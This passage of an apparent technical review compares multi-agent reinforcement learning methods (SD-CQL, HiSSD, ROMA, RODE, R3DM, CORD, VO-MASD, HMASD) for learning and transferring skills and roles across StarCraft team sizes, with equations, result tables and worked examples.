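SD-CQL ranks first on eight of the twelve task sets. It also ranks first on two further sets with a single source task, for a total of 10 out of 14. On the other four, its score is within 4% of the best score in relative terms, and the largest gap is about two percentage points.

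Most of SD-CQL's leads are small. The two large ones, 26 points on Stalker-Zealot with medium-expert data and 24 on Marine-Easy with medium-replay data, come from data of uneven quality. When an expert and a weaker team acted differently in the same situation, cloning has to imitate both, while a method that learns values can favour the action that worked out better.

The averages combine source and unseen tasks, where the results differ. With expert data on Marine-Hard, the better cloning transformer won 86% of its battles on the source tasks and SD-CQL won 76%. On the nine unseen tasks, SD-CQL was slightly ahead, with 59% against 58%. In 10m12m, SD-CQL won 20% of its battles and cloning won 8%, although SD-CQL's results there varied by 18 points between seeds.

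### SD-CQL with one source task

The most demanding tests use expert recordings of a single map. One set trains on 3m and tests on larger battles, and the other trains on 10m and tests on smaller ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | SD-CQL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 5m | 91.3% | 81.9% (cloning) |
| 3m | 8m | 45.0% | 38.8% (cloning) |
| 3m | 10m | 36.9% | 20.6% (cloning) |
| 3m | 12m | 30.6% | 15.0% (UPDeT-m) |
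| 10m | 8m | 100.0% | 98.8% (cloning) |
| 10m | 5m | 92.5% | 87.5% (ODIS) |
| 10m | 4m | 64.4% | 62.5% (ODIS) |
| 10m | 3m | 40.6% | 47.5% (UPDeT-m) |

SD-CQL transfers better than the other methods in seven of the eight tests. It won 31% of battles with four times as many marines as in training, which is notable, but the standard deviation across seeds was 26 points, so some runs must have won very few battles. Training on more source tasks helps far more than choosing a better method. After training on 3m, 5m and 10m together, SD-CQL won 92.5% of its battles in 12m.

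Wang and colleagues then removed the skill, the cloning loss or both. These averages include the source task:

| Variant | Trained on 3m | Trained on 10m |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| No cloning loss | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| No skill discovery | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| Neither | 57.0% | 12.1% |

Without the cloning loss, the agents trained on 10m lost every battle, even in 10m itself. Errors in the estimated values add up across ten agents, and the conservative penalty alone did not keep them small enough. With the cloning loss, adding the skill raised the average win rate by 32 points, and in 5m it raised the win rate from 28% to 93%. This is good evidence that the skill helps when the team is smaller than in training.

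The evidence is much weaker when the team grows. After training on 3m, the full method beat the version with neither component by less than four points, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 points across seeds. The skill helped only alongside the cloning loss. Plain conservative Q-learning on tokens did nearly as well, probably because estimating values for three marines is easy enough without the added components.

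Moderate changes to the settings made little difference in these tests. Moving $\eta$ between 0.3 and 0.7 shifted the averages by less than four points. Increasing the conservative weight $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2.5 raised the average after training on 3m from 58.8% to 65.6%, but lowered the average after training on 10m from 81.6% to 75.4%. So more conservatism doesn't always hurt transfer, despite Wang and colleagues' general warning.

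### When to use which method

The HiSSD and SD-CQL teams did not test their methods against each other, so the choice between them has to rest on separate experiments. When trained on near-expert recordings of several marine maps, the two perform similarly, with HiSSD averaging 61% on Marine-Hard's unseen tasks and SD-CQL averaging 59%.

SD-CQL does better than HiSSD on recordings of mixed quality, especially with mixed units. On Stalker-Zealot's unseen tasks with medium-expert data, it averaged 62%, against 40% for HiSSD. Both methods do poorly when the recordings of mixed units are uniformly mediocre. On Stalker-Zealot's unseen tasks with medium data, HiSSD scored 16.6% against 24.7% for ODIS in Liu and colleagues' runs, and 19.4% against 22.5% in Jeon and colleagues' runs. SD-CQL did no better than cloning on these tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that cooperation between different unit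 types is harder to learn from limited data.

HiSSD's contrastive loss needs more than one source task. With only one, there are no negative samples, so the fraction in $L_g$ is always 1 and the loss is always zero. SD-CQL doesn't compare tasks, and of the two methods only it has results from a single map, though only from expert recordings. With three or more varied source tasks, HiSSD has differences between tasks to use in separating common skills from task-specific ones.

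SD-CQL computes a value for every available action, which works for a marine with nine choices. A robot joint accepts any torque within a range, so SD-CQL would need another way to find the best action. HiSSD's decoder can output continuous actions, as it does in the HalfCheetah tests.

Liu and colleagues name training stability as HiSSD's main limitation. They also report win rates for the best policy in each run, which has to be identified through test battles. An operator with only recordings would have to deploy the final policy, which might be worse. Wang and colleagues report the final policy after 35,000 training steps, which is closer to what such an operator would get. For SD-CQL, the main risk is choosing a poor weight for the cloning loss, since removing that loss ruined the policy with ten agents. Starting at $\eta = 0.5$ is reasonable, and a few trial battles on a source task,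 if possible, would reveal a failure as complete as the one in 10m.

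## Learning roles and reassigning them in larger teams

ODIS, HiSSD and SD-CQL learn skills from recordings of several tasks to transfer them. Role learning began with a different aim, which was to let agents that share a network act differently. In most cooperative methods all agents share one network, which speeds up learning because every agent's experience trains it, but agents with similar observations then tend to act alike. Giving each agent a role as an extra input lets the network treat two similar marines differently.

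Most researchers who study roles want agents to learn to win one difficult battle with less training. They train online, by trial and error in the simulator, and test on the same map. Transfer is mostly a by-product of tying each policy to a role and not to a particular agent, which lets an added marine take up an existing role. Of the four main methods, ROMA and R3DM have results only on their training tasks. RODE and CORD also have results on new team sizes, and CORD has results with unfamiliar teammates.

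### A role drawn from the agent's own view

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, compute each agent's role from its current observation $o_i$. A network $f$ outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its role $\rho_i$, a list of three numbers, from that distribution:

$$(\mu_i, \sigma_i) = f(o_i), \qquad \rho_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i).$$

A second network generates the weights of the agent's own Q-network from its role. Two marines with nearly equal roles therefore have nearly equal policies, and a marine's policy changes as its observations change. During training, a QMIX mixing network combines the individual values. The total loss is $L_{TD} + \lambda_I L_I + \lambda_D L_D$, where the last two terms shape the roles.

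The first of them, $L_I$, is meant to make a role identifiable from behaviour. A role that depends on a single observation could flicker from step to step, so a recurrent network $q$ also predicts the role from the agent's history $\tau_i$, and the loss penalises disagreement:

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho_i \mid o_i)\,\|\,q(\rho_i \mid \tau_i, o_i)\big)\right].$$

Wang, Dong and colleagues derive this as a bound on the information that the history carries about the role once the observation is known. But they draw the role from the observation alone, so that information is zero by construction. At best, minimizing the loss makes the two predictions agree, which may still smooth the roles over time. This fits the experiments, where $L_I$ on its own made training steadier but raised win rates only slightly.

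The specialisation term $L_D$ matters more. For any two agents $i$ and $j$, it asks that either $j$'s behaviour fits $i$'s role or the two behave differently:

$$I(\rho_i; \tau_j \mid o_j) + d(\tau_i, \tau_j) > 1.$$

The first part is the information that $j$'s behaviour carries about $i$'s role, and $d$ is a learned measure of how dissimilar the two agents' histories are. Training scales both to between 0 and 1. If the information is 0.9, a dissimilarity just above 0.1 is enough. If it is 0.2, the dissimilarity must exceed 0.8. The loss also keeps the dissimilarities as small as possible overall, so the agents share a role unless their behaviour really differs.

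In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the roles ROMA learned changed with the situation. At the first step they depended on the marines' positions, which helped the team form an arc around the enemy. By the eighth step they depended on health, and the healthiest marines stepped forward while the others fired from further back. On MMM2, where a medivac (a flying medic), two marauders and seven marines face a stronger army, ROMA without its two role losses never won a battle. ROMA's gains over its stripped-down versions were largest on maps with more than ten agents.

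In *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) got worse results with ROMA on the same map. They trained it for two million steps, which was too few for it to win. Once several teammates had died, the surviving marines retreated to a corner out of the enemy's sight. This protected each marine but could not win the battle, and it filled the training data with idle steps.

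### Roles as groups of actions

RODE makes a role something simpler, a restricted menu of actions. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, first learn what each action does. An encoder maps every action $a$ to a vector $z_a$ of 20 numbers, and two predictors use that vector, the agent's observation and the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ to predict the agent's next observation $o_i'$ and the team's reward $r$:

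$$L_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \big\|p_o(z_{a_i}, o_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - o_i'\big\|^2 + \lambda_e \sum_i \big(p_r(z_{a_i}, o_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - r\big)^2\right].$$

Actions with similar consequences end up with similar vectors. After 50,000 of the usual two million training steps, the k-means clustering algorithm sorts the actions into groups. Each group becomes the set of actions available to one role, and these sets then stay fixed.

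Every few steps, usually five, a role selector gives each agent a role, and the agent chooses only from that menu until the next selection. In the terms of Sutton and colleagues this is a semi-Markov option. The selector turns the agent's history into a vector $z_{\tau_i}$ and scores each role by its product with the average vector of the actions on the menu:

$$Q_i(\tau_i, \rho_j) = z_{\tau_i}^\top\, \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{a \in A_j} z_a.$$

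A second network scores the actions available to the chosen role in the same way. Each level has its own QMIX mixing network during training. For the role selector, mixing discourages the whole team from choosing the same role at once, since that can lead to overkill.

On corridor, where six zealots face 24 zerglings, each zealot has 30 actions. The encoder grouped these into three roles: attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away from it. The six zealots have 729 joint choices of role, compared with 729 million joint choices of action. The agents learned to move to the edges of the map first so that the zerglings could not surround them. One zealot then drew away much of the enemy army while the others fought the remaining zerglings.

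RODE had the best win rate on ten of SMAC's fourteen maps, including all nine that the benchmark classes as hard or super hard. It learned more slowly than other methods on the easy maps, where there is little to gain from exploring. Grouping actions by effect accounts for most of the benefit. When actions were grouped at random, RODE did no better than QMIX. A two-level version that gave every role all the actions and used ordinary scoring networks also performed about as well as QMIX, so the hierarchy alone contributed little.

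### Adding a seventh action

This example uses invented numbers to show how RODE forms roles and extends them to a larger battle. A marine has six actions, each represented by a vector of only two numbers. The first number is roughly how far the action moves the marine towards the enemy, and the second is how much damage it does.

| Action | Vector | Role after clustering | Role's average vector |
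|---|---|---|---|
| Move north | (1.0, 0.1) | Advance | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Move east | (0.8, 0.1) | Advance | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Move south | (−0.9, 0.0) | Retreat | (−1.0, 0.0) |
| Move west | (−1.1, 0.0) | Retreat | (−1.0, 0.0) |
| Attack enemy 1 | (0.1, 1.0) | Attack | (0.0, 1.1) |
| Attack enemy 2 | (−0.1, 1.2) | Attack | (0.0, 1.1) |

Suppose the marine's history gives the vector (0.5, 1.0). The selector scores "advance" at 0.5 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.55, "retreat" at −0.5 and "attack" at 1.1, so the marine attacks for the next five steps. If the second network produces the same vector, it scores attacking enemy 1 at 1.05 and attacking enemy 2 at 1.15, so the marine shoots at enemy 2.

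A new map has a third enemy and therefore a seventh action, "attack enemy 3". RODE collects some experience on this map and trains a new action encoder on it. The new encoder's vectors are not comparable with the old ones, but the new action falls in the same cluster as the two old attacks. RODE then gives the new action the average of the two attacks' old vectors, (0.0, 1.1), and adds it to the "attack" menu. The role's average vector stays the same, so the selector works as before.

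The value of "attack enemy 3" is 1.10, the average of the values of the two old attacks, so it can never exceed the larger of them. A marine that always takes the highest-valued action will therefore shoot at enemy 3 only when the better-rated old target is dead or out of range. If a fourth enemy joined the same cluster, attacking it would have the same value as attacking enemy 3, however badly wounded either of them was. UPDeT avoids both problems by scoring each attack from its target's token.

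### Six zealots, then eighteen

Wang, Gupta and colleagues trained RODE on the corridor map for five million steps, then ran the policy on larger versions of the map without further training. The averaging step handled the attacks on extra enemies. To keep observations at a fixed length, the researchers sorted the units each zealot could see by distance and kept only the nearest five allies and 24 enemies, the same numbers as in the original battle. A new zealot needs no policy of its own because agents choose from shared roles.

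The policy won about half its battles on unseen maps with three times as many agents. The project's website, *RODE*, shows a replay of one of these battles, with 18 zealots against 36 zerglings. The team was three times as large as on corridor, but the enemy was only one and a half times as large, so each zealot faced two zerglings instead of four. The larger battle may well have been easier in this respect. Each zealot also ignored at least 12 of its 17 teammates.

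The result is striking for 2020, but no other method was tested on the same transfer, so it is hard to say how much of the 50% is due to roles. A policy that simply fought the nearest zerglings might also win some battles at two to one. The test is not strictly zero-shot, because the action encoder needs practice data from the new map, though the policy does not.

### Roles that lead to different futures

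ROMA derives a role from what an agent sees, and the later ACORM derives it from what the agent has done so far. Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) argue in *R3DM* that relying on history fails when agents have similar histories. Two drones that take off side by side near two fires have almost the same history, so they take the same role and fly to the same fire. R3DM still forms roles as ACORM does, by clustering the agents' histories and training each role code to match its own cluster and differ from the other clusters. It then adds a reward for roles that change what happens next.

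The target is the mutual information between the role and the agent's future, given its past. Goel and colleagues split it into an effect on actions and an effect on observations. The reward for the first is

$$r_{pol} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_i, z_i)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_i)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's action values turned into probabilities by a softmax and $\bar\pi$ is the average of those probabilities over all the roles currently in use in the team. If a drone's own role gives "fly left" a probability of 0.8 and the team's roles average 0.5, the reward is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 = 0.19$. If every role leads to the same action, the reward is zero.

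For the second effect, R3DM trains two models of the agent's next observation, one that receives the role and one that does not:

$$r_{dyn} = \beta_1 \log q(o_i' \mid \tau_i, a_i, z_i) - \log p(o_i' \mid \tau_i, a_i).$$

The reward is high when knowing the role makes the next observation easier to predict. Both rewards are multiplied by 0.05 or 0.1 and added to the task reward in ordinary QMIX-style training.

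The "future" in these experiments is a single step. Predicting two steps ahead was no better, and predicting five or ten steps ahead made results worse, probably because prediction errors build up. The model's input is also only one agent's history, which leaves out what the teammates are doing. This is an odd omission in a method for dividing labour, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation.

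R3DM raised win rates by up to 20% over earlier methods on SMAC and SMACv2, with five random seeds per map. The clearest gains came on three of SMAC's hardest maps, including corridor. In SMACv2's five-against-five battles, R3DM only matched ACORM's win rate for two of the three armies, and in ten-against-eleven battles no method learned much. Even on SMACv2, each team played the kind of battle it had trained on. R3DM's gains are therefore evidence about learning one task, and these experiments did not test whether its roles would work in a larger team.

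### Diverse roles for unfamiliar teammates

CORD has the most direct evidence on transfer of the four methods. Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CORD*, start from the idea that a team should not commit to a narrow set of roles if it does not know whom it will work with. They therefore maximise the entropy of the role distribution, a measure of how spread out the roles are. Entropy alone would be a poor goal, since purely random roles have plenty of it, so they add the constraint that an agent's role must respond to its teammates. With $c$ for the roles, $q$ for each agent's own information and $\bar I$ for a summary of the other agents' observations and their latest actions and roles, the entropy splits into two parts:

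$$H(c \mid q) = I(c; \bar I \mid q) + H(c \mid \bar I, q).$$

CORD measures the first part, how much each agent's role depends on its teammates, by comparing the agent's role distribution with the one it would have if a constant replaced the information about teammates. The KL divergence between the two becomes an extra reward. For example, if the excavators in a building team hit hard rock, some transporters should switch to clearing debris, and a transporter whose role ignores the excavators gets none of this reward.

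The second part is the variety that remains. CORD builds a matrix $A$ with one row and one column per agent, where $A_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two agents' role distributions. It uses the determinant $|A|$ as a second extra reward. For two agents the determinant is $1 - A_{12}^2$, which is 0 if their roles are identical and 0.86 at a distance of 1. The derivation assumes that $A$ is the covariance of the roles, so the determinant is better understood as a sensible bonus for variety than as a proven measure of entropy.

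Matsuyama and colleagues trained each method on SMAC battles with three to seven units a side, then tested it with two and eight. The teams consisted of marines; stalkers and zealots; stalkers, zealots and colossi; or medivacs, marauders and marines. The competing methods include REFIL, Iqbal and colleagues' method of random groups; COPA, in which a coach guides the agents; and ALMA, which allocates subtasks.

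| Test team | CORD | Best other method | ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and zealots | 69.6% | 66.0% (COPA) | 6.3% |
| 8 stalkers and zealots | 49.1% | 43.4% (REFIL) | 5.2% |
| 2 medivacs, marauders and marines | 28.8% | 25.4% (REFIL) | 4.3% |
| 8 medivacs, marauders and marines | 71.3% | 61.7% (ALMA) | 5.7% |
| 2 with colossi | 54.3% | 58.3% (COPA) | 6.0% |
| 8 with colossi | 59.0% | 57.2% (REFIL) | 5.7% |
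| 2 marines | 59.3% | 80.9% (ALMA) | 5.6% |
| 8 marines | 65.5% | 79.1% (ALMA) | 4.8% |

CORD leads in five of the eight tests, but only its ten-point lead with eight medivacs, marauders and marines is much larger than the variation between seeds. Each test team is just one unit outside the training range, a much smaller step than RODE's. ROMA's figures are weak evidence about transfer because Matsuyama and colleagues had to adapt it to changing team sizes, and it also did badly on its training tasks in a separate navigation game.

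In four more SMAC tests, the trained agents controlled between one and four members of a team of five, and built-in agents controlled the rest. CORD came first in three of these, and in eight of all twelve tests. These four tests are closer to ad hoc teamwork than to transfer between tasks.

Matsuyama and colleagues also removed the two extra rewards in a game where agents collect resources and defend a home. They trained with teams of two to four, and the difference between the two kinds of test is large:

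| Test | CORD | Without the extra rewards | Random roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New team of 5 | 183 | 176 | 118 |
| New team of 6 | 211 | 202 | 140 |
| Team of 5, some unfamiliar | 139 | 93 | 110 |
| Team of 6, some unfamiliar | 166 | 113 | 133 |

The extra rewards added about 4% on new team sizes, which is within the variation between seeds, and nearly 50% with unfamiliar teammates. CORD's ability to handle a larger team in this game therefore comes mostly from its network and its varied training teams. With unfamiliar teammates, even random roles did better than roles learned from the task reward alone, perhaps because agents trained without the extra rewards had come to depend on their teammates' habits. CORD also needs every agent's observations at run time because a central controller assigns the roles.

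### Teaching a small team first

Nguyen and colleagues take a different route to larger teams. They train role assignment in a small team, where good behaviour is easy to demonstrate, and let the larger team continue learning from there. Their roles sit inside the mixing network:

$$Q_{tot} = b + \sum_{k} w_k\, \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_i \lambda_{ik} Q_i\Big), \qquad \lambda_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_{ik} = 1, \quad w_k \ge 0.$$

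The weight $\lambda_{ik}$ is the degree to which agent $i$ fills role $k$, and $w_k$ is the credit that role receives for the team's result. A small network computes each agent's weights from that agent's own observation, so the same network works for four agents or eight. The structure resembles Qatten's, with a role in place of each attention head. Agents don't use the mixing network during battles, so these roles affect only how agents learn and are not inputs when they act.

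An additional loss gives some roles different time horizons by training each to predict the team's reward with its own discount factor. With illustrative factors of 0.99 and 0.8, a reward ten steps away is weighted by 0.90 for the first role and 0.11 for the second. The first role suits an agent that guards a camp, and the second suits an agent that shoots whatever is in sight.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a hunting game where predators can pick up arrows to shoot prey or tools to defend camps, and the game ends with a penalty if prey enters a camp. They pre-trained a team of four on 50 demonstrations with two camps, then moved to teams of eight that learned by trial and error. With three camps, the larger team learned to defend all of them before hunting, while QMIX converged on a worse strategy. QMIX's mixing network can't transfer between team sizes, so this comparison doesn't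 show how much of the advantage came from the roles and how much from pre-training.

The StarCraft test is fairer, because one competitor, DyMA-CL, also carries its policies from smaller teams to larger ones. The team grew from three marines to five and then nine, always facing one more enemy marine than it had, and each side had buildings to protect. Nguyen and colleagues' method outperformed DyMA-CL, QMIX and ROMA on both larger maps, but without the time-horizon loss it learned nothing useful with nine marines. These results show faster learning in the larger team, but they are not evidence of zero-shot transfer, so they don't help an operator who cannot train the larger team.

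A more recent result suggests that copying one policy across a team can work well when the division of labour is set from outside the team. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) tests this with teams that collect objects and are assigned regions to favour. Teams of three, four and five used copies of one of the four policies that a team of four had learned, without retraining. The team of five earned 3.6% less reward than one trained from scratch. The team of four earned 7.1% less than with its original four policies, so adding a fifth agent did not itself cause a large loss.

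### Fixed labels, frozen roles and too many roles

A role can turn into a permanent label for a unit. On MMM2, ROMA's roles at the start of a battle matched the unit types, with a learned dissimilarity of 0.96 between different types and 0.08 within a type. This makes sense for a medivac, which heals while the others shoot. But a role that matches unit type adds little information if the agent's observation already includes its type, and it doesn't help divide the work within a team of twelve marines.

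Labels tied to an agent's number are worse for transfer, because a role that belongs to "agent 3" has no meaning for an eleventh agent added to a team of ten. Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave each agent's number out of its observation. A designer can check for both kinds of label by swapping two marines' starting positions, which should also swap their roles.

Shuffling the roles among agents is another useful control. In teams of language models that search for answers together, *ExRole* (2026) compares roles learned from the team's past work with manual roles, random roles and the learned roles in shuffled order. The learned roles did best, which suggests that their content matters, not just the presence of a label. None of the four battle methods has a published test quite like this, although CORD's comparison with random roles comes close.

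Roles can also stay the same when they should change. In RODE an agent can switch roles every five steps, but each role's menu of actions never changes after the first 50,000 steps, when the agents still play badly. Goel and colleagues argue that such static menus prevent effective coordination. Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that the interval between role selections had a large effect on win rates, and that five or seven steps was usually satisfactory. ROMA recomputes the role at every step and needs an additional loss to keep it stable.

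A change in agents' role codes doesn't prove that their behaviour has changed. In one SMAC battle that Goel and colleagues examined, ACORM's role codes formed distinct clusters at the first step, but by step 20 agents from every cluster were attacking together. In the same battle, one of R3DM's stalkers lured three zealots away from the main fight. Comparing what agents in different roles do is therefore safer than looking at a plot of their codes.

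Most designers choose the number of roles by hand. RODE uses three roles when all enemies are of one type, five when they differ and two when there is a single enemy. When Goel and colleagues varied the number from two to eight on a map with eight units, the final win rates were statistically indistinguishable, but agents learned fastest with three roles. With eight roles, each unit can end up in a role of its own, and the agents then lose the benefit of sharing experience.

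CORD has no list of roles, but its bonus for variety can have the same effect. The determinant is zero whenever any two agents have identical role distributions, whatever the rest of the team is doing, so the bonus pushes twelve marines towards twelve different roles. CORD's results on marines are consistent with this. Matsuyama and colleagues ran ALMA with a single subtask, and so with no division of labour, and it beat CORD by 22 points with two marines and 14 with eight. They suspect that too much variety hurts teams of identical units. For a family such as 3m and 12m, a designer should therefore compare any role method with a single-role version before concluding that the roles help.

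## Deciding which agent uses which skill, and for how long

A skill helps a larger team only if the right agents use it at the right moment. Each marine has to choose its skill while seeing only part of the battlefield, and the team can lose the fight if the wrong marines use a good skill.

### Learning to infer the full-state skill

Local-global alignment in ODIS is a form of distillation in which the local encoder learns to reproduce the predictions of the full-state encoder, which has more information. According to *Latent Skill Discovery*, the local encoder reuses the last layer of the full-state encoder, so training changes only the features that the marine extracts from its history.

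The value estimates that pick the code in battle use the same features, so alignment improves the information behind the choice without dictating it.

Distillation cannot supply information that the history lacks, and it can make the local encoder overconfident. Suppose a marine's history fits two situations that are equally common in the recordings. In one, the full-state encoder gives code A a probability of 99%, and in the other it gives codes A and B 50% each. The average probability of code A is 74.5%, but the local prediction that minimises ODIS's loss is 91%. ODIS puts the local probabilities first in the KL divergence, and that order heavily penalises giving weight to a code whose full-state probability is near zero in either situation. With the order reversed, the best prediction would be the average.

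SD-CQL doesn't need this alignment because its encoder never uses the full state. But its marines still choose skills separately, so their choices may not fit together.

### Errors across a team

Suppose each marine infers the right skill with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then all the marines are right 81% of the time in a team of two, 59% in a team of five and 28% in a team of twelve. Each marine in the team of twelve would need to be right 98.3% of the time for the whole team to reach 81%. A team can often survive one mistake, and twelve marines make at most one 66% of the time. Even so, an accuracy that is good enough in 3m may be too low in 12m.

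Marines run copies of one network, and those that stand together see and miss much the same units, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all twelve had identical views, they would all be right 90% of the time and all wrong the other 10%, making both complete success and complete failure far more common than if their errors were independent. Errors also persist, because a marine whose view hardly changes will probably repeat its last choice.

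Two agents with the same view and the same network will choose the same skill, even when the team needs them to choose different ones. If one marine should draw fire while its neighbour shoots, for example, both will draw fire or both will shoot. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery*, call this skill duplication. They see a risk of it in ODIS and in the older method of *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (2019), because in both methods each agent chooses its skill based on its own observations.

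### Skills for subgroups

Agents can reduce these errors by making fewer, larger choices. An agent that holds a skill for several steps has fewer chances to disagree with its teammates. RODE does this by selecting roles less often than actions. If a skill also covers several agents, the skill itself coordinates their actions.

VO-MASD (Chen and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) uses an encoder to compress the next five steps of each agent's observations and actions into an embedding, a list of numbers. A grouping function then assigns agents to groups one at a time, based on the full state and the choices of the agents before them. A group may contain only one agent. The method replaces each group's embeddings with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of skills. A decoder learns to reproduce the recorded actions from each agent's observations and skill code.

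The two versions of VO-MASD differ in their codebooks. VO-MASD-3D has a separate codebook for each group size, and a skill for three agents is a set of three codes, one for each agent. VO-MASD-Hier has only two codebooks. A bottom code describes what one agent does, a top code describes what its group does, and the decoder receives both. An attention layer combines the members' embeddings before the method looks up the top code, so groups of any size can share the same top codebook.

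For a group of $m$ agents, VO-MASD-3D minimises

$$L = -\sum_{l=0}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log \pi\big(a^i_{t+l}\mid o^i_{t+l}, e^i\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\|\mathrm{sg}(z^i)-e^i\|^2+\beta\,\|z^i-\mathrm{sg}(e^i)\|^2\Big],$$

where $z^i$ is agent $i$'s embedding, $e^i$ is its code and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The first sum is the familiar reconstruction term, now over five steps. The rest moves the codes towards the embeddings and the embeddings towards the codes.

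Grouping is a discrete choice, so gradients cannot pass through it. Chen and colleagues train the grouping function by reinforcement learning, with $-L$ as the reward. They argue that the function will therefore form a group only when this improves the reconstruction, so each group reflects a real pattern of cooperation. In VO-MASD-3D, however, each group size has its own codes, so the improvement could come partly from having more codes to choose from.

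A joint skill can correct one agent's error. As an invented example, suppose each embedding is a single number, near 1 for stepping forward and near 0 for firing from the back. The recordings contain three patterns for three marines: (1, 0, 0), where one draws fire and two shoot; (1, 1, 1), where all advance; and (0, 0, 0), where all stay back. In a new battle, the marines produce 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. On its own, the second marine would step forward, because 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0. The squared distances from the group's three numbers to the patterns are 0.41, 0.81 and 1.21, so the group takes (1, 0, 0) and the second marine fires from the back.

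The drawback is that the group can never use a combination missing from its codebook, such as (1, 1, 0). Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off with VO-MASD-Mixed, which learns the same codes as VO-MASD-3D but lets each agent independently pick the nearest single code. VO-MASD-Mixed consistently outperformed VO-MASD-3D, but VO-MASD-Hier outperformed both on the two hardest maps, so keeping group skills whole can help when the codebook is suitable.

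### Reusing subgroup skills in new battles

For each new task, Chen and colleagues freeze the encoder's codebooks, the grouping function and the decoder, and train only a policy that produces one embedding per agent every five steps. They train it online with MAPPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent has its own policy and all agents share a value estimate based on the full state. The skills transfer unchanged, but the transfer is not zero-shot because the policy that chooses them still needs training in the new battle.

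The frozen grouping function also needs the full state at run time. Chen and colleagues tried three alternatives on 7m:

| How agents get their codes | Information needed in battle | Result against the full-state grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent chooses a group from its own observation | Its own view and earlier agents' group choices | Worse |
| A fixed rule repeatedly assigns the closest match between a subgroup and a skill | All agents' embeddings | Comparable or better |
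| VO-MASD-Mixed | Each agent's own embedding | Comparable or better |

Grouping from local observations did worst, which is direct evidence that a partial view makes grouping worse. Chen and colleagues suggest also giving each agent its history. The fixed rule doesn't need the full state, but it becomes slow in large teams because the number of possible groups grows quickly. For example, there are 792 ways to choose five marines from twelve.

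In the marine experiments, the skills came from expert recordings of 3m and 5m, and the unseen maps were 7m and 10m. Agents with skills from VO-MASD-3D or VO-MASD-Hier learned to win more often than agents with ODIS's skills or single-agent skills, and the gap was widest on the unseen maps. In 10m, the ODIS agents mostly began by moving to a corner, probably a habit from the smaller maps, while one group of VO-MASD agents attacked as another fanned out. Chen and colleagues trained the ODIS agents online, like the others, so the comparison tests ODIS's skills but not its offline second stage.

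On maps with mixed units, the source task was MMM, an even battle between teams of one medivac, two marauders and seven marines, and the target task was the harder MMM2. VO-MASD-Hier had the clearest lead there, but MMM2 play made up less than 5% of the recordings, so the target was not strictly unseen. Chen and colleagues added this play because they expected skills from MMM alone to fail with any method.

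The choice of source tasks also mattered. With recordings from 3m and 10m instead of 3m and 5m, VO-MASD-3D did far better in 10m, as expected when the target task is in the data. Limiting groups to three agents lowered its performance, so the larger groups were useful. On 7m, skills of five steps beat skills of two, ten or fifteen steps. Even the fifteen-step skills did better than ODIS's, although they were too rigid for a map they had not been trained on.

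Chen and colleagues then removed nearly all the reward, leaving only 20 points for eliminating every enemy. In 7m, 10m and MMM2, MAPPO and QMIX never won a battle, and HMASD, the method of Yang and colleagues, also failed. All three versions of VO-MASD that use multi-agent skills learned to win, with VO-MASD-Hier the best overall. Five-step skills reduce a 180-step battle to 36 decisions, so a random sequence of choices is more likely to reach the reward. But VO-MASD had also learned from expert recordings, which MAPPO, QMIX and HMASD lacked, so its gain over them reflects both the subgroup skills and the expert data.

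### Assigning skills to the whole team

HMASD (Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery) prevents duplication by assigning all the skills centrally. A transformer reads the full state and every agent's observation, picks a skill for the whole team, and then picks individual skills one agent at a time:

$$Z \sim \pi_h(Z \mid s, \mathbf{o}), \qquad z^i \sim \pi_h(z^i \mid s, \mathbf{o}, Z, z^1, \dots, z^{i-1}).$$

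The second marine's skill thus depends on the first marine's. After the assignment, each agent acts on its own observation and skill for $k$ steps. Yang and colleagues assigned skills every 25 steps in 3m, where battles last at most 100 steps, so the team needs global information at most four times per battle.

HMASD learns its skills online. Its reward combines the team's score with two bonuses for recognisable skills, similar to DIAYN's, one for the team skill and one for each agent's individual skill. In a small game with two agents, an agent must stand on a button to open the way to the matching diamond. HMASD learned one team skill per diamond and four individual skills, one for each button and one for each diamond. It then sent one agent to the button and the other to the diamond.

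In three small SMAC battles where the game's only reward was 1 for a win, HMASD learned to win while MAPPO and a centralised transformer learned nothing. HMASD did much worse when it reassigned skills very often or very rarely. However, its bonuses also reward useless behaviour, such as a marine walking to an empty corner, and only 12 of the 50 individual skills it learned in these battles helped the team.

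VO-MASD outperformed HMASD in seven-a-side battles on SMACv2, where the units and starting positions vary. HMASD had learned skills for that specific task, while VO-MASD's skills came from teams of three and five. Chen and colleagues suggest that one skill for a whole team is too inflexible when the team's composition keeps changing. The result isn't evidence against assigning skills centrally, because VO-MASD's grouping function also uses the full state.

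### A coordinator that stays after training

The coordinator that Lee and colleagues propose in their 2026 position paper, for teams that an operator already monitors, would stay in place at run time. They call the arrangement centralised training with mixed execution. The coordinator policy $\pi_C$ sees the full state and sends every agent a skill, role or goal at intervals of $k$ steps:

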